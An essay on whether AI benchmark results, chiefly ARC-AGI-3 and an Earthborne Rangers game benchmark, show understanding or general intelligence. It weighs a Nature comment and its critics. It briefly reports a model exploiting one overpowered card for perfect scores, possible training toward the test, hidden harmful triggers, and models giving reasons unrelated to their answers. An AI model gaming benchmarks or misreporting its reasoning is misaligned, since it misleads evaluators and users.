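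In ARC-AGI-3, the games without instructions, the score also depends on how many moves a player takes. According to The Decoder, the score for each level is the human baseline divided by the model's moves, then squared, with a maximum of 1. If the baseline is 10 moves and a model takes 100, it gets 1%.

Leading language models scored about 3% on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025, and Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% in July 2026. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster:

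| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | Set-up that preserves the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | About 0.5% or less | Not reported |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Not reported |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

At the end of October, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) still reported the same two figures for Astra. The early and late scores may not be strictly comparable, because the human baseline in March was the second-best of ten players on each game, and the median that ARC Prize used in September is easier to match.

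The software around Astra mattered more than how long it reasoned. When the software preserved its reasoning, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every level of effort, but in the standard set-up its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move and kept only a notepad would also do worse, and we wouldn't conclude that they were bad at understanding games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet rejects software made specially for the test but accepts general settings that every customer can use. This rule is sensible for measuring what the model can do when people use it.

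Astra needed about half as many moves per level as the human baseline. This refuted one of ARC Prize's predictions from before the launch, that AI would need many more moves than people even on games it could solve.

That doesn't settle which of them learns more efficiently, because the answer depends on what we count. The 99.9% run cost about $18,800 and covered at most 110 of the 135 games, since the other 25 are public, so it cost at least $170 per game. ARC Prize estimates that the electricity to power a human brain would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game. Astra also learned from a vast amount of text before it saw any of the games, which counts against it under Chollet's definition. But people bring decades of experience and whatever evolution built into their brains, and nobody knows how to compare that with Astra's training.

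Some of the gains may also come from preparation for this kind of puzzle. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. It stated the hidden rules of one game before its first move, but when another game combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. These results are consistent with training on similar puzzles, although outsiders can't check what Anthropic used. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the related worry that definitions like Chollet's may end up measuring skill at one class of puzzle.

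### Whether any score would count

A defender of the understanding criterion could accept that Astra understands these games. When ARC Prize let Astra write code, it built a model of each game. For a maze with moving guards, it wrote a program that compared its predictions with what happened. This is close to what the philosophical accounts require, because Astra can work out what would follow from a different move and correct itself. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, as ARC Prize itself stresses, so understanding one doesn't imply understanding a business or a friendship.

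Another possible answer is that the tests so far have left something out. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) argues that better benchmark scores don't show that a system meets the structural requirements of general intelligence, because existing benchmarks don't test all of them. This answer is reasonable if its supporters name the missing tests before anyone runs them, but we can't learn anything from the results if they look for a new requirement after each success.

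A supporter of Searle can consistently say that no score would be evidence of understanding, but then low scores can't be evidence against it either. Suppose we think there is a 40% chance that a model understands new games, and that it has an 80% chance of scoring high if it does and a 20% chance if it doesn't. A low score lowers our estimate to 14%, and a high score raises it to 73%. The size of each change depends on the numbers we choose, but a result can't be evidence against a claim unless the opposite result would be evidence for it. Anyone who cited the scores from March 2026 as evidence that AI doesn't understand should have changed their mind at least a little in September.

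The question also has practical consequences, because an independent panel of experts will have to decide what evidence counts if OpenAI claims to have reached AGI. Scientific American reports that an October 2025 agreement requires the panel to verify any such claim, and that the result affects Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology.

### Practice at a board game

If intelligence is efficient learning, an intelligent system should get better with practice. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that leading models didn't get better at *Earthborne Rangers*, an obscure card-based adventure game in which a player explores a wilderness and pursues up to 21 objectives. The models played the same opening section 10 or 30 times and could keep notes. Only the last fifth of their games counted.

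Their scores stayed roughly flat, far below an expert human's 20 objectives. Newer models did better than older ones, but only because they started higher. This is the difference Chollet draws between skill and learning, and a single score would not have shown it.

The models seem to have done poorly partly because they lost cards too quickly. Dangers in the game remove cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert loses about 0.6 cards per round, and random play loses 3.5. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1, so they got about half as many rounds per day as the expert. Players also choose their deck before each game, and the choice can double the best possible score. The models tried few options, even though they could use most of their games to experiment. With advice from an experienced player, they completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, although a more detailed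 guide later helped more.

The finding was soon out of date. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that since Astra's release, leading models have on average beaten the median human player and occasionally matched the best. The human scores come from 13 people who finished a study that allowed up to 60 hours of play. According to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page listing one researcher's reports, Astra got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one very powerful card. Epoch AI then banned the card because it let players skip much of what the game was supposed to test. The best human player had used it too, so finding it wasn't a sign of poor understanding, but a player can find one good trick without learning to manage the rest of the game.

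Epoch AI measures learning directly by comparing a model's score after ten games with its score when it gets only two. In July, the difference was about zero or negative. By October, Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from the extra practice in one set-up, and other leading models gained two or three. These gains may be underestimates because, according to an outside audit in July, the note-taking system might hide what models could learn. The gains are good evidence that models can now learn from experience at this game, but not that they learn as efficiently as people.

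### The Nature comment and its critics

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in Nature in February 2026, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks and their colleagues Mikhail Belkin and Leon Bergen argue that AI already has human-level general intelligence. They start from the idea that a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can. They accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but think we can recognise clear cases without one.

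In passages that Daily Nous quotes, they agree with Turing that we should judge a machine's understanding by its behaviour, as we do with other people. They answer the objection that language models have no model of the world by saying that having one requires only the ability to say what would happen if things were different. This makes understanding a kind of performance, which a test can detect. A commenter on Daily Nous objected that they don't address Searle's Chinese room, which could also answer hypothetical questions.

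They also reject Chollet's emphasis on efficiency. They say a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level is just as good as one who took a single year. Chollet can agree that the two players are equally skilled and still call the faster learner more intelligent, so the example restates the disagreement.

In *AI and the human mind*, a reply in Nature, Vannacci (2026) argues that people and language models are not comparable black boxes. We don't fully know how human minds work, but we know that language models predict text using statistics, and he thinks this explains their behaviour without any need for understanding. However, knowing that a model predicts text doesn't tell us how. Othello-GPT, for example, predicts moves using an internal record of the board. Vannacci would accept AGI only if a system's known mechanism couldn't fully account for its behaviour. But any machine's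 mechanism accounts for its behaviour if we know enough about it, and the same may be true of brains. If so, a complete explanation of the brain would mean that people aren't intelligent by his standard.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a better version of the objection, also on Daily Nous. He thinks that when we infer intelligence from behaviour, we should consider everything we know about how the behaviour came about. A quick look is usually enough to tell that fruit in a shop is real, but not if we know that many people have been making convincing fakes. This explains why the same exam result can be strong evidence of intelligence in a student and weaker evidence of it in a model trained on thousands of similar exams. But it doesn't show that the model lacks intelligence, since we still have to find out whether it is a fake.

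Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that different processes can produce the same outputs. They cite a comparison in which language models often gave news sources the same ratings as people. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people often withheld judgment, while the models still gave confident answers. This is a real problem, but the researchers found it by examining more of the models' behaviour, which supports the view that a broad enough test can detect such differences.

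*Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". General intelligence in Schneider's looser sense, which even dogs have, falls far short of AGI. The evidence in Chen and colleagues' comment makes a good case that language models have general intelligence in this sense. It is less clear that they can do almost everything a person can, because they are much better at some tasks than at others.

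### Which criterion for which purpose

We should start with performance when we forecast what AI systems will be able to do. Scores over time show how fast a skill is improving, whether or not the system understands what it is doing. Evidence of understanding helps us predict performance on tasks that nobody has tested yet, because a system that has learned a general rule is more likely to handle them than one that has learned many special cases. Chollet's measure is also useful, since a system that learns quickly may soon do things it can't do now.

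Performance also comes first when we judge danger. A program that shuts down a hospital's computers does the same damage whether or not it knows what a hospital is. But safety tests only show what a system did under certain conditions, so we also need to look inside it for harmful goals or triggers, such as an instruction to delete files in 2030. This search does not test whether the system understands what it is doing. A dangerous system may be worse if it understands its task, because it can adapt when people change their defences. Epoch AI adds that a system that learns on the job could gain dangerous abilities after its release, when safety testing is over.

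Understanding matters more for trusting an answer when the question is unfamiliar and the answer is hard to check. We rely on a calculator because of its record and design, and we can trust a mathematical proof from any source if we can check every step. But if a patient has a rare combination of illnesses, there may be no record of similar cases and no quick way to check the advice. We then want to know whether the adviser understands why a treatment works and notices when the evidence is weak. Asking for reasons helps only a little, because a model can give good reasons that played no part in its answer. Tech Policy Press' *The Illusion of AGI or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* similarly argues that a model that passes the bar exam behaves as if it knows the law during the exam, but not in practice if it doesn't value truth.

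Credit for a discovery depends more on how it was made than its usefulness does. A drug cures just as many patients if a program found it by trying a million molecules at random, but we would credit the people who chose the molecules and recognised the result. We would have more reason to credit the program if it had picked a promising molecule because it understood how the disease works. Quattrociocchi and colleagues discount some of AI's mathematical proofs because they mostly recombine existing techniques. That standard alone is too strict, since many human proofs do the same. A better test is whether the system can explain why its proof works and adapt it to a related problem.

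On many views, a being's moral status depends on whether it can have good or bad experiences, or whether it has desires of its own. Neither performance nor understanding alone settles moral status. A newborn baby does badly at almost every cognitive test and still matters for its own sake, while few people think we can wrong a chess engine by switching it off. A mouse can suffer without understanding why it is in pain, and a system might understand how brakes work without feeling anything or caring what happens to it.

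Both criteria may still provide indirect evidence. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* points out that several theories of consciousness imply particular cognitive abilities. If one of these theories is right, finding those abilities in an AI system would be some reason to think it is conscious. But the system might have acquired them without being conscious, and even a conscious system might have no pleasures, pains or desires. We would still need to know whether anything can go well or badly for the system itself, and passing every test in this section might not tell us.
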